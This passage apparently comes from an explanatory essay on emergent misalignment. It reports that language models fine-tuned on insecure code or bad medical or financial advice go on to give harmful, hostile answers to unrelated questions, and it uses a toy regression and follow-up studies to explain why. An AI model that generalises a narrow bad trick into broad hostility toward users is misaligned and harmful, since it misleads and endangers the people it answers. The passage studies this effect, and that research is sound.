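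### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying kind of generalization when they fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it differs from removing a model's safeguards, because the models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

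Later researchers produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In one experiment, a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. This adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds the product of two lists of numbers to one weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A change this small probably redirects something the model had already learned.

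A small regression shows how such a spread could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is sg + c when it writes code and sg + m when it gives medical advice. The parameter g belongs to a feature that both tasks share, c belongs only to code, m belongs only to medical advice, and s is the strength of the shared feature. The parameters g, c and m start at zero, and the training data require a score of 1 on code. Gradient descent again finds the exact fit with the smallest norm.

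| Strength of shared feature, s | Extra condition | Score on code | Score on medical advice | Norm of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | None | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Advice must stay at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The score on advice rises even though the data contain no medical advice, and it rises more when the shared feature is stronger. A narrow solution exists, but it needs larger parameters, and training finds it only if we add a condition.

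The 2026 follow-ups on real models look similar. Soligo and colleagues penalized changes to the model's output probabilities to find ways of fine-tuning that avoid the broad misbehaviour. The Intelligibberish blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarizes research in which the broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and better withstood disturbances to the model.

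In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach narrower solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no run that fit the training data equally well and behaved much better on other questions. They also found that the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the internal values for training prompts and test questions in partly the same directions, as we would expect if the two shared features.

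Emergent misalignment is therefore consistent with describing training as regression, but predicting it is harder. According to Intelligibberish, researchers surveyed AI safety experts before running the experiments, and the experts did not predict the result. To predict it from the toy regression, the experts would have had to know that insecure code and hostile answers share a strong feature.

This is a problem for the claim that the model is the dataset. If "the dataset" means the fine-tuning examples, the claim is false, because those examples are compatible with both narrow and broad misbehaviour. If it also includes the model's original training text, the claim is more plausible, since the shared features presumably came from that text. But Zhao's grammar experiment shows that models trained on identical examples can learn different rules when the random seed changes.

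In Davis's bank example, a careful designer could foresee the theft by asking what increases a balance. Someone who inspected Betley's fine-tuning data would find insecure code and no questions about power or harm. Inspecting the data is still worthwhile because it can reveal the bad examples, but estimating how far their influence will spread requires measuring the model that engineers are about to train.
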